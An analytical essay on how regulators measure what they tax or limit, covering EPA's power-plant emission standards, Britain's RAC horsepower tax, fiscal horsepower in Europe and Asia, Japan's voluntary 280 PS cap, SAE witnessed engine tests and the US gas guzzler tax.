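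The surviving limits may not last, because on the same day EPA proposed to repeal them too, arguing that section 111 of the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate power plants over global climate change. EPA held a public hearing on 1 and 2 October, according to its *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*, and comments closed on 2 November. Environmental and health groups sued over the partial repeal in September (Gopal, 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA’s Latest Attempt*), and a coalition of states and cities followed on 1 October. As of 3 November, the D.C. Circuit had not ruled on the merits (Jones, 2026, *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*).

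### Effects on the plants companies built

There is little evidence that switching from limits per unit of fuel to limits per unit of electricity changed which plants owners chose to build. The 1998 rule could not have done much on its own, because EPA expected it to affect only 17 new utility boilers. The rule also covered about 381 new industrial boilers, but they kept limits per MBtu. Birchwood and Northampton emitted about half of what the output-based limit allowed, and a limit that is so easy to meet gives an owner little reason to improve the heat rate.

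The industry's argument that fuel costs already reward efficiency also looks strong for NOx. Plant B in the first example uses 3 MBtu less fuel per MWh than plant A, which saves $9 if fuel costs $3 per MBtu. B also emits 0.45 pounds less NOx per MWh, which is worth 45 cents if removing a ton costs $2,000. These prices are illustrative, but with them the fuel saving is worth 20 times as much as the NOx reduction. The fuel saving would matter less to a regulated utility that can pass its fuel bill on to customers.

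CHP is a more promising place to look for an effect, because an input-based limit gives no credit for its main advantage. Cox, Brown and Jackson argue that input-based limits are a barrier to efficient industrial technology and that output-based limits would increase the use of CHP. *Encouraging Combined Heat and Power with Output-Based Emission Standards* (2006), a background paper for state officials from the State Clean Energy–Environment Technical Forum, gives a fuel saving of 35 per cent for a CHP system with 75 per cent efficiency. That figure does not show how many companies built CHP plants because of output-based limits. Comparing construction in states that changed their limits with construction in states that did not would be a better test.

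There is evidence that companies take the CO2 limits into account. E&E News' *Gas plant permits still include EPA's carbon rules* reports that in January 2026, while the repeal was pending, Georgia issued a permit for a new gas plant with a 12-month average limit of 905 pounds of CO2-equivalent per MWh, in line with the first phase of the 2024 rule. But that limit corresponds to a heat rate of about 7.7 MBtu per MWh, which a modern combined-cycle plant, which uses its exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, can normally beat.

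EPA's cost estimates also suggest that it expects companies to build plants that meet most of the remaining limits even without the standards. The agency puts the savings from the partial repeal at up to $310 billion, but expects repeal of all the remaining standards to save only $370 million in compliance costs over 20 years. EPA is arguing for repeal, so it has little reason to understate that figure.

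## Fiscal horsepower and taxes on engine size

Britain's annual tax on car "horsepower" lasted almost forty years. Unlike a power plant limit, it required no meters, because the figure came from a formula devised by the Royal Automobile Club (RAC), a motorists' organisation:

RAC horsepower = D² × N ÷ 2.5

D is the bore, or cylinder diameter, in inches, and N is the number of cylinders. With the bore in millimetres, the divisor is about 1,613. Hodgson shows in *The RAC HP (horsepower) Rating* that the formula follows from ordinary engineering, although it looks arbitrary because it omits the stroke, which is the distance the piston travels.

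### Where the formula came from

Burning gas pushes the piston down the cylinder, and the work it does is the average pressure times the piston's area times the stroke. In a four-stroke engine, each cylinder gets one such push every two revolutions. One horsepower is 33,000 foot-pounds of work per minute, so each cylinder delivers:

efficiency × pressure × (πD² ÷ 4) × stroke × (revolutions per minute ÷ 2) ÷ 33,000

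The piston goes down and up once per revolution, so its average speed is twice the stroke times the revolutions per minute. The stroke and revolutions in the formula therefore amount to a quarter of the piston speed. The RAC assumed a pressure of 90 pounds per square inch, a piston speed of 1,000 feet per minute and a mechanical efficiency of 75 per cent. With these values, each cylinder delivers 0.75 × 90 × 0.785D² × 250 ÷ 33,000 horsepower, which is about 0.4D², or D² ÷ 2.5.

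The formula omits stroke because it assumes a fixed piston speed of 1,000 feet per minute, which an engine with a 4-inch stroke reaches at 1,500 revolutions per minute and one with a 5-inch stroke at 1,200. Engineers of the time thought that much higher piston speeds would cause too much wear, so the formula was a fair estimate of the power a sound engine could deliver.

The RAC horsepower rating seems not to have been meant for taxation. Anders Clausager, writing in the Society of Automotive Historians' *Automotive History Review* (2015), dates it to 1906 and describes it as a guide for buyers comparing cars in catalogues. Sir Peter Bennett, an MP whose companies supplied parts to carmakers, told the Commons that it began as a way of handicapping races (Hansard, 1947). Moss Motoring's *Stroke Me* says that the RAC developed it in 1910 at the government's request, but that date must be too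 late, because David Lloyd George used the rating in his 1909 budget.

Lloyd George's tax had wide bands. From 1920 the rate was £1 per horsepower, with nearly any fraction rounded up and a minimum charge of £6. The rate fell to 15 shillings (£0.75) in 1935 and rose to 25 shillings (£1.25) in 1940.

### How the rating drifted

By 1924 the Austin Seven's 747 cc engine produced 10.5 brake horsepower, measured at the crankshaft. Its four cylinders, each with a 2.2-inch bore, gave it an RAC rating of 7.7, so owners paid tax on 8 horsepower despite the car's name. Manufacturers began putting both the RAC rating and the actual output in the names of their cars. The 1938 Alvis 12/70, for example, was rated at about 12 horsepower and produced about 70.

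All three assumptions had become outdated. Hodgson reports that designers in the late 1930s often accepted piston speeds of about 2,750 feet per minute, and that mechanical efficiency had reached 80 to 90 per cent. Even with the pressure unchanged, those two improvements would have roughly tripled the power for a given bore. Cylinder pressures had also risen, and Hodgson says the better engines commonly produced three to four times their rating.

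Much of this would have happened without a tax, because fuel and materials improved. The government could perhaps have updated the divisor. When Parliament debated the tax in 1920, Sir R. Cooper complained that the bill let the Ministry of Transport alter the formula by regulation, and so double the tax (Hansard, 1920). But the formula stayed the same until 1947, and updating the divisor would not have removed the incentive to use narrow cylinders.

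### What a narrow cylinder saved

The MG TC, a small sports car introduced in 1945, had four cylinders with a bore of 66.5 mm and a stroke of 90 mm. Its fiscal rating was 66.5² × 4 ÷ 1,613, or 11.0 horsepower. A four-cylinder engine of the same 1,250 cc with equal bore and stroke would have a bore of 73.6 mm and a rating of 13.4 horsepower.

| | MG TC engine | "Square" engine |
|---|---|---|
| Bore × stroke | 66.5 × 90 mm | 73.6 × 73.6 mm |
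| Capacity | 1,250 cc | 1,250 cc |
| RAC rating | 11.0 hp | 13.4 hp |
| Taxed as | 11 hp | 14 hp |
| Annual tax at 25 shillings per hp | £13 15s | £17 10s |

The narrow engine saved its owner £3 15s a year but had less potential for power, because wider cylinders leave room for larger valves and a shorter stroke lets an engine turn faster at the same piston speed. At 5,000 revolutions per minute, the TC's pistons averaged about 2,950 feet per minute, while those of the square engine would have averaged about 2,400.

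Lengthening the stroke added power because engines could exceed a piston speed of 1,000 feet per minute. If that had been a firm limit, a longer stroke would have gained little power, because the engine would have had to turn more slowly.

### Did the tax shape British cars?

The evidence is best for long strokes. Clausager reports that the average ratio of stroke to bore in British cars rose from 1.12 in 1907 to 1.37 in 1911 and 1.52 in 1924. Long strokes were also common outside Britain in the early 1920s, so that rise alone proves little, but foreign designers then returned to shorter strokes while the British did not. Among small engines of 1938–39, thirteen British designs averaged 1.56 and sixteen from continental Europe averaged 1.19. Germany had abolished its annual tax on new cars in 1933. The Opel Olympia's 1,488 cc engine, with a bore larger than its stroke, was rated at 16 horsepower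 in Britain, where most 1,500 cc cars were rated at 12.

Historians disagree about whether the tax also made cars smaller. Roy Church calls the claim that it created the British light car "without foundation", while William Plowden says the tax was basic to the industry's whole strategy by 1920. George Maxcy and Aubrey Silberston take a middle position, and think the tax almost certainly encouraged long strokes and also encouraged small engines in general. They put the difference in tax between an 8 and a 12 horsepower car at only about £3 a year in the late 1930s. Clausager replies that this was a large sum for someone who had bought a used car for £50 and earned £4 or £5 a week.

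Church is right that light cars came before the 1920 tax, but this does not settle whether taxation encouraged them, because the 1909 tax already favoured small bores. There were also other causes. Fenn (1927), in *The English Light-Car and Why*, lists tight money and squeezed middle-class incomes alongside the tax. German manufacturers continued to build mostly small cars after Germany's own tax ended, when fuel was expensive and incomes were lower than in Britain. The tax probably strengthened an existing preference for small cars.

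The horsepower tax did more to increase the number of models. Bennett told the Commons that manufacturers made an 11.9 horsepower engine to stay under 12 and a 9.5 to stay under 10. By 1936 Morris offered eight models between 8 and 25 horsepower. Its 14, 16 and 18 horsepower engines differed only in their bore, which kept the cost down, but Morris could not match the economies of an American factory. In 1941 Chevrolet made over a million cars with the same engine and chassis design.

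### Protection and exports

The tax was hard on the Ford Model T. Its four cylinders, each with a 3.75-inch bore, gave it a rating of 22.5 horsepower, so under the 1920 scale it was taxed £23 a year, while the Morris Cowley was taxed £12. The Morris cost more to buy but replaced the Ford as Britain's most popular car. Motor Sport's *Veteran Edwardian Vintage, March 1981* (1981) says the tax killed off many Model Ts, and Clausager considers it the main reason the Morris replaced the Ford.

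This does not show that the government designed the tax to protect British manufacturers. Lloyd George wanted motorists to pay for roads, and he chose a formula their own club had proposed. Ford began building Model Ts in Manchester in 1911, so the tax also fell on cars made in Britain. Christopher Shawcross, who led the call for reform in 1947, said that the tax had deterred American imports "whether this was deliberately done or not". He also said that manufacturers had acquired a vested interest in keeping it. Bennett replied that the industry had never asked for the tax but had naturally taken advantage of it.

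The 33⅓ per cent import duty seems to have provided more protection than the horsepower tax. The government removed the duty in 1924 and restored it in 1925. In the meantime, imports rose from about 25,000 cars to almost 50,000, even though the horsepower tax was still in force. Some buyers may have hurried to import before the duty came back, so the figures probably overstate its normal effect. In the longer run, the horsepower tax encouraged American companies to set up in Britain and design cars for that market. Ford had little success with its Dagenham factory until it introduced an 8 horsepower model in 1932.

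The complaint about exports is only partly justified. Between 1934 and 1938 Britain exported 18.5 per cent of the cars it made, compared with 5.9 per cent for the United States, and its share of the Australian market rose from 28 to 41.5 per cent in about the same period. The exported cars were mainly small. According to Hansard, Sir G. Fox told the Commons during the Finance Bill debate in late 1945 that 8 horsepower cars had made up 71 per cent of Morris's exports in 1937–38. He also said that a 14 horsepower Morris had cost as much in Melbourne as a 32 horsepower American Buick.

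Large British cars sold poorly abroad. The government cut the tax rate by a quarter, partly to help exports, but in 1939 the Chancellor, Sir John Simon, told Parliament that the hoped-for increase in exports of high-powered cars had not happened. The cut may have been too small to change what manufacturers designed. American manufacturers would also have kept the advantage of much larger production runs under any British tax.

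### From bore to volume to a flat rate

In December 1944 the government announced that it would tax displacement instead of bore, at £1 per 100 cc. The Auckland Star's *Motor Car Tax* (1945) gave the planned starting date as 1 January 1946, but the tax began a year later and applied only to cars first registered on or after 1 January 1947.

Under the new tax, both engines in the table would have cost £13 a year, so the tax no longer rewarded narrow cylinders. But it was higher for large engines with a long stroke, even though many supporters hoped the reform would encourage larger cars for export. The annual tax on a new car with Morris's 25 horsepower, 3,485 cc engine would have risen from £31 5s to £35.

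Manufacturers had also argued over the width of the steps. Fox, speaking for the Nuffield organisation, which made Morris cars, wanted steps of 100 cc. He said Ford and Vauxhall, both American-owned, preferred 200 or 400 cc. With wide steps, a company whose engines fell just above a line would have had to redesign them.

On 17 June 1947 the Chancellor, Hugh Dalton, announced a flat rate of £10 for new cars of any size, to "divorce design from taxation". The clause (Hansard, 1947) took effect on 1 January 1948 and covered cars first registered since the start of 1947, so the capacity tax lasted only a year. Older cars continued to pay 25 shillings per RAC horsepower. In May 1952 the government was still asking Parliament to replace this dual system with a single rate of £12 10s (Hansard, 1952).

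Long-stroke engines also outlasted the tax. Moss Motoring attributes this to a lack of money for new engines after the war, and gives as an example the Austin-Healey 100 of the 1950s, which had a stroke of 111.1 mm. By 1959 Ford's Anglia had a bore of 81 mm and a stroke of only 48 mm.

### Fiscal horsepower in France and Germany

Germany based its fiscal horsepower on displacement from the start. Under its 1906 formula, a four-stroke engine of 1,000 cc counted as 4 horsepower after rounding up. The formula multiplied displacement by 1.5 for two-stroke engines, which have a power stroke on every revolution instead of every second one. German cars also came to carry two numbers, one for fiscal horsepower and one for actual horsepower. The Mercedes-Benz 10/50 of 1929 was rated at 10 horsepower and produced 50. In 1928 the government dropped the horsepower calculation for cars and taxed engine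 size directly.

France's 1913 formula included the stroke and the engine's maximum speed, which made it closer to a measure of power than the British one. But manufacturers declared the speed themselves and had a reason to understate it. A 1956 circular replaced the declared speed with a constant equivalent to 1,800 revolutions per minute, far below what petrol engines of the 1950s could reach. The rating for petrol engines became 5.73 fiscal horsepower per litre, so a 375 cc Citroën 2CV came to 2.15, which was rounded to 2.

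After 1945 France also charged a steep annual tax on cars rated above 15 fiscal horsepower, or roughly three litres. Clausager says this hastened the end of luxury makes such as Delahaye and Talbot. In 1955 only 0.2 per cent of new cars in France had engines above 2.5 litres, compared with 7.5 per cent in Britain under the flat rate. But Germany's share was 0.5 per cent, even though its tax rose only in proportion to engine size, so France's steep scale cannot explain the whole gap.

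In 1978 France added the gearbox to the formula:

fiscal horsepower = m × (0.0458 × C ÷ K)^1.48

Here m is 1 for petrol and 0.7 for diesel, C is the engine capacity in cubic centimetres, and K is the car's speed in km/h at 1,000 revolutions per minute, averaged across the gears. A 1,600 cc petrol car with a K of 20 had a rating of 6.8, which rounds to 7. Gearing it 10 per cent higher cut the rating to 5.9, which rounds to 6. Higher gears can save fuel because the engine turns more slowly at a given speed, but they also make the car sluggish, and drivers may respond by staying in a lower gear.

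### Power without volume

A displacement tax does not account for cylinder pressure or engine speed, which also determine power. A turbocharger raises the pressure by using the exhaust to drive a compressor, which forces more air into the same volume.

Italy's tax rules gave manufacturers a strong reason to fit turbochargers. In the 1980s Italy charged value-added tax of 38 per cent on petrol cars above 2,000 cc and about half that on smaller ones, so exceeding 2,000 cc raised a car's price by about 16 per cent. Ferrari sold Italian buyers a 1,991 cc version of its 3-litre sports car with about 155 horsepower. In 1982 it added a turbocharger, which raised output to about 220 horsepower with the same displacement. Maserati also built turbocharged 2-litre cars for the Italian market.

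Japan taxes *kei* cars, a class with limits on both engine and body size, at lower rates. The engine limit was 360 cc from 1955, 550 cc from 1976 and 660 cc from 1990. The 1987 Suzuki Alto Works got 64 horsepower from a turbocharged 543 cc engine, and manufacturers then voluntarily capped the power they declared for the class. The limits on length and width have held up better because they restrict the car's size directly, whereas technical improvements can get more power from an engine of the same size.

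China's sales tax on cars has had seven displacement bands since 2008, with rates from 1 per cent for engines up to 1 litre to 40 per cent for those above 4 litres. The rate rises from 5 to 9 per cent at 2 litres and from 12 to 25 per cent at 3 litres. A manufacturer can stay in the 5 per cent band by selling a turbocharged 2-litre engine instead of an ordinary 2.5-litre one. The smaller engine may well burn less fuel in gentle driving, so the switch is not necessarily gaming the tax, but the tax no longer reflects how powerful the car is.

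A *rotary* engine makes it hard to say what the volume is. It has a three-sided rotor in place of pistons, with a chamber on each side. Mazda's best-known version has two rotors, with chambers of 654 cc:

- Counting one chamber per rotor gives 1,308 cc, the figure Mazda advertises.
- Counting the air taken in over two turns of the output shaft, as for a four-stroke piston engine, gives 2,616 cc.
- Counting all three chambers of each rotor gives 3,924 cc.

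Japan's annual car tax multiplies the first figure by 1.5. The result is 1,962 cc, just inside the band that ends at 2 litres.

Motor sport needed similar *equivalence factors* so that different engines could race in the same class. The international federation multiplied the capacity of turbocharged rally engines by 1.4. Peugeot gave its 205 Turbo 16 a 1,775 cc engine, which counted as 2,485 cc and fell just within the 2,500 cc class. The federation later raised the factor to 1.7. No single factor could suit every turbocharged engine, because the gain in power depends on how much pressure the designer uses.

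Electric motors have no displacement, so legislators have had to decide separately how to tax electric cars. Dalton's 1947 clause set a flat rate of £7 10s for them. Missouri, which still uses the RAC formula for licence fees, puts them in the 12 to 23 horsepower bracket. However powerful an electric car is, Japan taxes it at the same rate as the smallest ordinary petrol cars.

### Countries that switched to power

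Italy has based its annual car tax on kilowatts since 1998. France switched that year to a formula that combined power with CO2 emissions, and since 2020 has used power alone to set the fiscal rating of new cars. Spain still uses displacement for ordinary engines but power for electric ones. By the late 1990s, European type approval, the official certification of a model before sale, supplied a tested power figure for every new car, whereas a tax office in 1909 had nothing comparable.

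Japan, China and Belgium still use displacement for important car taxes, and Germany combines it with CO2. Displacement is easy to check and hard to change after the car is sold, whereas new software can increase a turbocharged engine's power in minutes. Established interests probably also help keep these taxes in place. Japanese companies have built factories and model ranges around the *kei* limits, and a tax on power would raise the cost of some cars that people bought because they were cheap to own.

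## Japan's voluntary cap on declared engine power

A limit on power, unlike a tax on engine size, gives manufacturers no reason to build narrow cylinders or fit turbochargers, but someone has to measure the power. From about 1989 to 2004, Japanese carmakers had an agreement not to advertise any ordinary model in their home market at more than 280 PS (metric horsepower). This is 206 kilowatts, or 276 of the slightly larger horsepower used in Britain and the United States. The agreement had no legal force, and no outside body tested engines to enforce it, so a company could comply by printing 280 PS in its brochure even if the engine produced more.

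### How the cap began

The Japan Times' *Why Japan finally got its foot off the brake* (2008) traces the industry's habit of *jishu-kisei*, or "mutual self-restraint", to the mid-1970s. The police and government were worried about *bosozoku*, gangs who sped around on motorcycles and in cars. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers' Association (JAMA) suggested that its members stop marking speedometers above 180 km/h and fit a device that cut off the fuel at that speed.

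JAMA made a similar request about power in the late 1980s, according to The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History*, which draws on The Japan Times. More than 10,000 people had died on Japan's roads in 1988, and JAMA believed that high speeds were partly to blame. It asked for a limit of around 280 horsepower, timed to coincide with the release of Nissan's Fairlady Z sports car. The car went on sale in July 1989 with a turbocharged 3-litre engine that Nissan rated at exactly 280 PS, according to the company's *Fairlady Z 300ZX* (2011). The limit therefore probably came from the most powerful car on sale, not from any study of crashes.

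The cap's starting date, purpose and later history are less certain. Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman's Agreement Explained* dates the cap to 1989 and says it was also meant to prevent a horsepower war. *JDM 280horsepower gentlemans agreement came to the end*, a forum post by go go go (2004), summarises a Sankei newspaper report that apparently gave the starting year as 1990. Another post, *Gentleman's Agreement removed* by GlobeCLK (2004), claims that the cap was due to last only three years, that carmakers kept it to save money when the economy weakened, and that the transport ministry eventually saw an economic case for lifting it. GlobeCLK cites no source for these claims, so they are best treated as enthusiasts' lore.

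The accounts of how the power cap started attribute the request to JAMA alone. The ministry may well have encouraged the cap informally, since government concern had prompted the speed limiter.

### Declared and measured power

Nissan sold three generations of its Skyline GT-R under the cap. The second and third each had new engine parts, but Nissan declared 276 horsepower for all three.

In Jalopnik's *I Took My Nissan Skyline GT-R To A Dyno To Find Out*, Doug DeMuro tests a first-generation car on a chassis dynamometer, which measures power at the wheels. Manufacturers declare power at the engine, and the gearbox, shafts and differentials lose some of it. If they lose 15 per cent, a 276 horsepower engine should deliver about 235 horsepower to the wheels. DeMuro's car delivered 281 in each of three runs.

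The corresponding figure at the engine is about 312 horsepower assuming a 10 per cent loss, or 331 assuming 15 per cent. DeMuro put it at roughly 320. The dynamometer gave the same result in three runs, but it could still have been inaccurate, and the car had a non-standard exhaust. If Nissan's figure was right and the loss was 10 per cent, however, the exhaust and any dynamometer error must together have added 33 horsepower at the wheels, which seems too much. RB Motoring's *Does the stock R32 GTR really only make 276 horsepower?*, a vendor's blog post, collects several other dynamometer results for the model and also arrives at about 280 horsepower at the wheels, although at least one of those cars had a modified exhaust too.

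Mitsubishi declared 276 horsepower for the twin-turbo GTO in Japan and 320 for the same car in the United States, where it was called the 3000GT VR-4. Car Throttle reports that the two had no mechanical differences and calls their identical torque of 308 pound-feet the "dead giveaway". The torque is weaker evidence than Car Throttle suggests, because peak torque normally occurs at a lower engine speed than peak power, so two engines can have the same peak torque but different peak power. At 6,000 revolutions per minute, 276 horsepower requires 242 pound-feet and 320 requires 280, and an engine that peaks at 308 could produce either. The conclusion that Mitsubishi understated the Japanese figure therefore depends on the claim that the cars were mechanically the same, which Jalopnik also makes.

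Even the Fairlady Z may have exceeded the cap. All Andorra's *Nissan 300 ZX (Z32). Red version with tuning*, which cites no source, lists 300 horsepower at 6,400 revolutions per minute for the twin-turbo version, while Nissan declared 276 at the same engine speed.

| Model | Declared in Japan | Other figure | Basis of the other figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Skyline GT-R (1989) | 276 hp | 312–331 hp | 281 hp measured at the wheels, plus an assumed loss of 10–15% |
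| Mitsubishi GTO twin turbo | 276 hp | 320 hp | Mitsubishi's declaration for the US version |
| Nissan Fairlady Z twin turbo | 276 hp | 300 hp | Unsourced specification |

Only the GT-R figure comes from a measurement, and nobody tested a representative sample of new cars. The higher figures quoted for later models, such as 350 horsepower for the last of the three GT-Rs, are hearsay.

Some manufacturers may really have built weaker engines for Japan. According to go go go's summary of the Sankei report, the cap ended partly because producing cars to two standards, one for Japan and one for export, was inefficient. Declaring two different power figures for the same car would cost almost nothing, so this reason makes sense only if some of the cars were different. The summary also mentions a view that manufacturers had designed brakes and suspensions around 280 PS and fallen behind foreign rivals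 as a result. The cap may have held back large saloons, whose buyers cared little about hidden power, more than the sports cars that made it notorious.

### Why the false figures lasted

A manufacturer that overstates an engine's power risks complaints from customers who have it tested, but a buyer who paid for 276 horsepower and got 320 has no reason to complain. Understating power probably lost manufacturers few sales, because most sports car buyers knew the declared figures were too low.

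Rival companies had the equipment to test each other's cars, but a company that exposed a competitor would have drawn attention to its own 280 PS models. They all also benefited from not having to compete on advertised power. As long as every brochure listed the same number, no company had to answer a rival's 300 PS with 320. The cap was supposed to protect other road users, who had neither the equipment nor much reason to check the declared figures.

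JAMA was in a poor position to enforce the cap because it would have had to accuse its own members. It also tolerated open exceptions for limited editions from the manufacturers' tuning divisions, such as the Nismo 400R, a reworked GT-R with a declared 400 PS.

The declared power figures were inaccurate because the companies bound by the cap supplied them. Power was also poorly suited to road safety in some respects, but that didn't cause the inaccuracy. Any other performance metric would have had the same weakness if the companies had reported it themselves, and the direction of the error would have depended on what each company stood to gain. European carmakers, for example, later had a reason to declare CO2 values that were too high.

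### Limits that were easier to check

Anyone with a test track could check whether a car's speed limiter worked. The limiter's weakness was its setting of 180 km/h, which was 80 km/h above the highest legal speed in Japan at the time. In March 2010, officials told a government panel on speeding that only 1.4 per cent of fatal crashes involved a driver doing more than 100 km/h when they noticed the danger, and they doubted that compulsory limiters would be worth the cost (Cabinet Office of Japan, *第４回 最高速度違反による交通事故対策検討会 議事録*, 2010). Japan had already stopped requiring a chime that sounded above 100 km/h, which many drivers disconnected because it irritated them.

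A speed limiter can do more when it is set at a speed drivers often reach. Japan later required 90 km/h limiters on heavy trucks. *大型貨物自動車のスピードリミッタ装着の効果の概略*, an official summary of a survey from fiscal 2005, reports 44 fatal motorway crashes involving heavy trucks in 2004, compared with an average of 58 a year from 1997 to 2002. Fatal rear-end crashes by trucks travelling above 90 km/h fell from an average of 24.5 a year to 13. Crashes between trucks and vehicles joining the motorway increased, probably because more trucks were staying in the inside lane. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the fall was largest in the type of crash the limiter was most likely to prevent.

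Japanese motorcycle makers also had a voluntary cap, but it was on engine capacity, an input metric for which a false figure would have been easy to expose. According to Honda's company history, the makers sold nothing above 750 cc in Japan until the industry abolished the limit in 1988. That year Honda imported its larger Gold Wing from its American factory.

Like the 280 PS cap, the voluntary ceiling of 64 PS (47 kilowatts) for *kei* cars applies to declared power, but it has lasted much longer. The legal limits on engine and body size leave less room for a power race, but they do not make the ceiling redundant. The British company Caterham has sold a *kei*-class sports car in Japan with a 660 cc Suzuki engine producing about 80 PS. Unlike a displacement limit, a power ceiling can apply to electric cars, and Nissan rates its electric *kei* car, the Sakura, at 47 kilowatts. However, the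 Sakura has about twice the torque of a turbocharged petrol *kei* car, so it pulls away more strongly with the same declared power.

### The end of the cap

Imported cars were exempt, and by 2004 Porsche and Mercedes's AMG division were selling cars in Japan with around 400 horsepower. Japanese companies were selling more powerful versions of their luxury cars abroad. According to go go go's summary, JAMA decided in June 2004 to end the cap. The News Wheel reports that in July JAMA's chairman, Itaru Koeda, called for the cap to end and told the press that the association had found no relationship between speed and road deaths.

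On 7 October 2004, Honda introduced a new Legend, a large saloon with a 3.5-litre engine and a declared 300 PS (Honda, 2004). It was an unlikely car to break a cap intended to restrain dangerous driving. Honda priced it at 5.25 million yen and hoped to sell 500 a month. On the declared figures, it also had less power for its weight than the Fairlady Z, which had set the cap. The Legend weighed 5.87 kilograms per PS, while the Fairlady Z, at 1,570 kilograms and 280 PS, weighed 5.6.

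A car like the Fairlady Z needs less than 100 PS to hold the speed limiter's maximum of 180 km/h on a level road, assuming typical air and rolling resistance. Most of the remaining power therefore affects acceleration, which also depends on weight. A cap on PS per kilogram would have targeted acceleration more directly, but it would also have allowed heavier cars to have more powerful engines.

Koeda's claim about deaths, at least as reported, is hard to accept. Japan's Cabinet Office lists a decline in high-speed crashes among the reasons for the fall in road deaths, along with greater use of seat belts, less drink-driving and safer vehicles. The 2010 panel also heard that drivers were exceeding the speed limit in 36.3 per cent of fatal crashes on ordinary roads and 64.3 per cent on motorways and similar roads. Many of these drivers would have been travelling well below 100 km/h, where neither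 a 180 km/h limiter nor a 280 PS cap would have made much difference.

Koeda may have meant that JAMA had found no link between *engine power* and deaths, which is more plausible but still doubtful. American research suggests that power affects how people drive. *Effects of vehicle power on passenger vehicle speeds* matched 26,659 vehicles observed during spring 2013 with official records of their horsepower and weight. IIHS's *Vehicles are packing more horsepower, and that pushes up travel speeds* (2016) reports that the more powerful of these vehicles had higher average speeds and were more likely to exceed the limit, particularly by 10 miles per hour or more. People who like driving fast may choose powerful cars, so the study does not establish how much a power cap would slow drivers down.

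### Witnessed engine tests in the United States

American car advertising also relied on power figures that manufacturers measured themselves. In 2004 the engineering society SAE tightened its test code, leaving companies less freedom to choose, for example, which accessories the engine drove during the test. In 2005 it added a voluntary certification procedure, SAE J2723, under which a manufacturer can describe an engine's power as SAE-certified only if an independent witness attended the test.

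Several companies then restated the power of engines they had not changed. Toyota cut its figure for the Camry's 3-litre V6 from 210 to 190 horsepower, and Honda cut its figure for the Acura RL, the American version of the Legend, from 300 to 290. General Motors raised its figure for the Corvette Z06 from an announced 500 horsepower to a certified 505.

The stricter code and the witnesses were introduced at almost the same time, so the restatements do not isolate the effect of outside observation. Toyota's and Honda's reductions probably resulted more from the code, which applied whether or not a witness was present. The Japanese industry, to which both companies belonged, had under-declared power at home, where a high figure broke the agreement, but the two companies' American figures were too high, in a market where a high figure helped sell cars. A witness makes either kind of misstatement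 harder, but only for the engine being tested, so someone still has to check that the engines in cars on sale match it.

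## Stepped taxes on fuel economy and CO2

The US gas guzzler tax and the CO2 taxes that European countries charge on cars use performance metrics measured in official tests. Both kinds of tax set the amount owed in steps, based on the test result. Cars continued to change after legislators fixed these steps in law.

### The gas guzzler tax

Congress created the gas guzzler tax in the Energy Tax Act of 1978. Manufacturers and importers pay it on every new car whose fuel economy falls below a threshold in miles per gallon (mpg), and the amount appears on the window sticker. Figures in Sallee and Slemrod show how the tax tightened:

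| Year | Tax applies below | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 15.0 mpg | $200 | $550 |
| 1981 | 17.0 mpg | $200 | $650 |
| 1982 | 18.5 mpg | $200 | $1,200 |
| 1983 | 19.0 mpg | $350 | $1,550 |
| 1984 | 19.5 mpg | $450 | $2,150 |
| 1985 | 21.0 mpg | $500 | $2,650 |
| 1986–90 | 22.5 mpg | $500 | $3,850 |
| 1991 onwards | 22.5 mpg | $1,000 | $7,700 |

The 1991 rates still apply. They start at $1,000 for a car rated between 21.5 and 22.4 mpg and rise with each 1 mpg drop in the rating, up to $7,700 for cars below 12.5 mpg.

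One extra mpg saves much more fuel in a car with low fuel economy than in an economical one, and the tax schedule roughly reflects this. Over 12,000 miles, going from 13 to 14 mpg saves 66 gallons and cuts the tax by $1,000, or $15 for each gallon saved in a year. Going from 21 to 22 mpg saves 26 gallons and cuts the tax by $300, or about $12 a gallon. The step at which the tax begins is an exception, because going from 22 to 23 mpg saves 24 gallons and cuts the tax by $1,000, or $42 a gallon.

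The rating combines a city test, weighted 55 per cent, and a highway test, weighted 45 per cent, according to EPA's fact sheet *Gas Guzzler Tax* (2011). The calculation averages gallons per mile, so a car that gets 19.5 mpg in the city test and 27.3 mpg in the highway test uses 0.55 ÷ 19.5 + 0.45 ÷ 27.3 = 0.0447 gallons per mile, or 22.4 mpg.

The tax code calls for the test procedures of the 1975 model year, or for procedures that give comparable results. EPA has changed its tests since then, so it corrects the result with a formula, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Gas Guzzler Tax* section:

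taxable mpg = F × [(0.55 × a × c) + (0.45 × c) + (0.5556 × a) + 0.4487] ÷ [(0.55 × a) + 0.45] + W

F is the combined mpg, a is the highway figure divided by the city figure, and c is 0.0013. W depends on how many of the cars sold fall into certain weight classes. It is zero for many models and adds about 0.2 mpg to a model like this one if every car sold is in the 3,000-pound class. In the example, a is 1.4, so the correction multiplies F by 1.0067. Even with W at zero, the correction raises the rating from 22.38 to 22.53, which rounds to 22.5, and the manufacturer owes nothing instead of $1,000.

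EPA has therefore kept the meaning of a taxable mpg close to what it was in 1975, but Congress has not adjusted the tax rates for inflation. US consumer prices rose by a factor of about 2.3 between 1991 and 2024, so the top rate would have needed to be about $17,700 in 2024 to keep its value. By 2024, the $1,000 rate was worth about $430 in 1991 dollars, less than the $500 rate it replaced in 1991.

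### Why few cars pay it

In 1978 new cars averaged about 20 mpg in the official tests, so a tax starting at 22.5 mpg would have covered most of the market. But separate federal standards soon required each manufacturer's cars to average 27.5 mpg, and engines improved. Sallee and Slemrod report that by 2008 only 77 of 1,248 combinations of engine and transmission were taxed. The tax raised about $172 million that year. Even if every taxed car had owed only the $1,000 minimum, only about 172,000 cars would have been taxed, in a year when Americans bought about 13 million new cars and light trucks. Most of the models still taxed are sports or luxury cars, according to the Department of Energy's *FOTW #1183, April 26, 2021* (2021).

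Congress wanted fewer gas guzzlers, so some of this decline is a success. But once an ordinary car is safely above 22.5 mpg, the tax gives its manufacturer no reason to improve its fuel economy. Fuel economy at a given horsepower rose markedly between 1978 and 2004, and manufacturers could use much of that progress to make cars more powerful without paying the tax.

The exemption for light trucks, a category that includes pickups, vans and sport-utility vehicles (SUVs), is a separate weakness, and raising the threshold would not have fixed it. A car rated at 21 mpg is taxed $1,300, while an SUV rated at 15 mpg is not taxed, although it burns 40 per cent more fuel per mile. If the SUV counted as a car, the tax would be $4,500.

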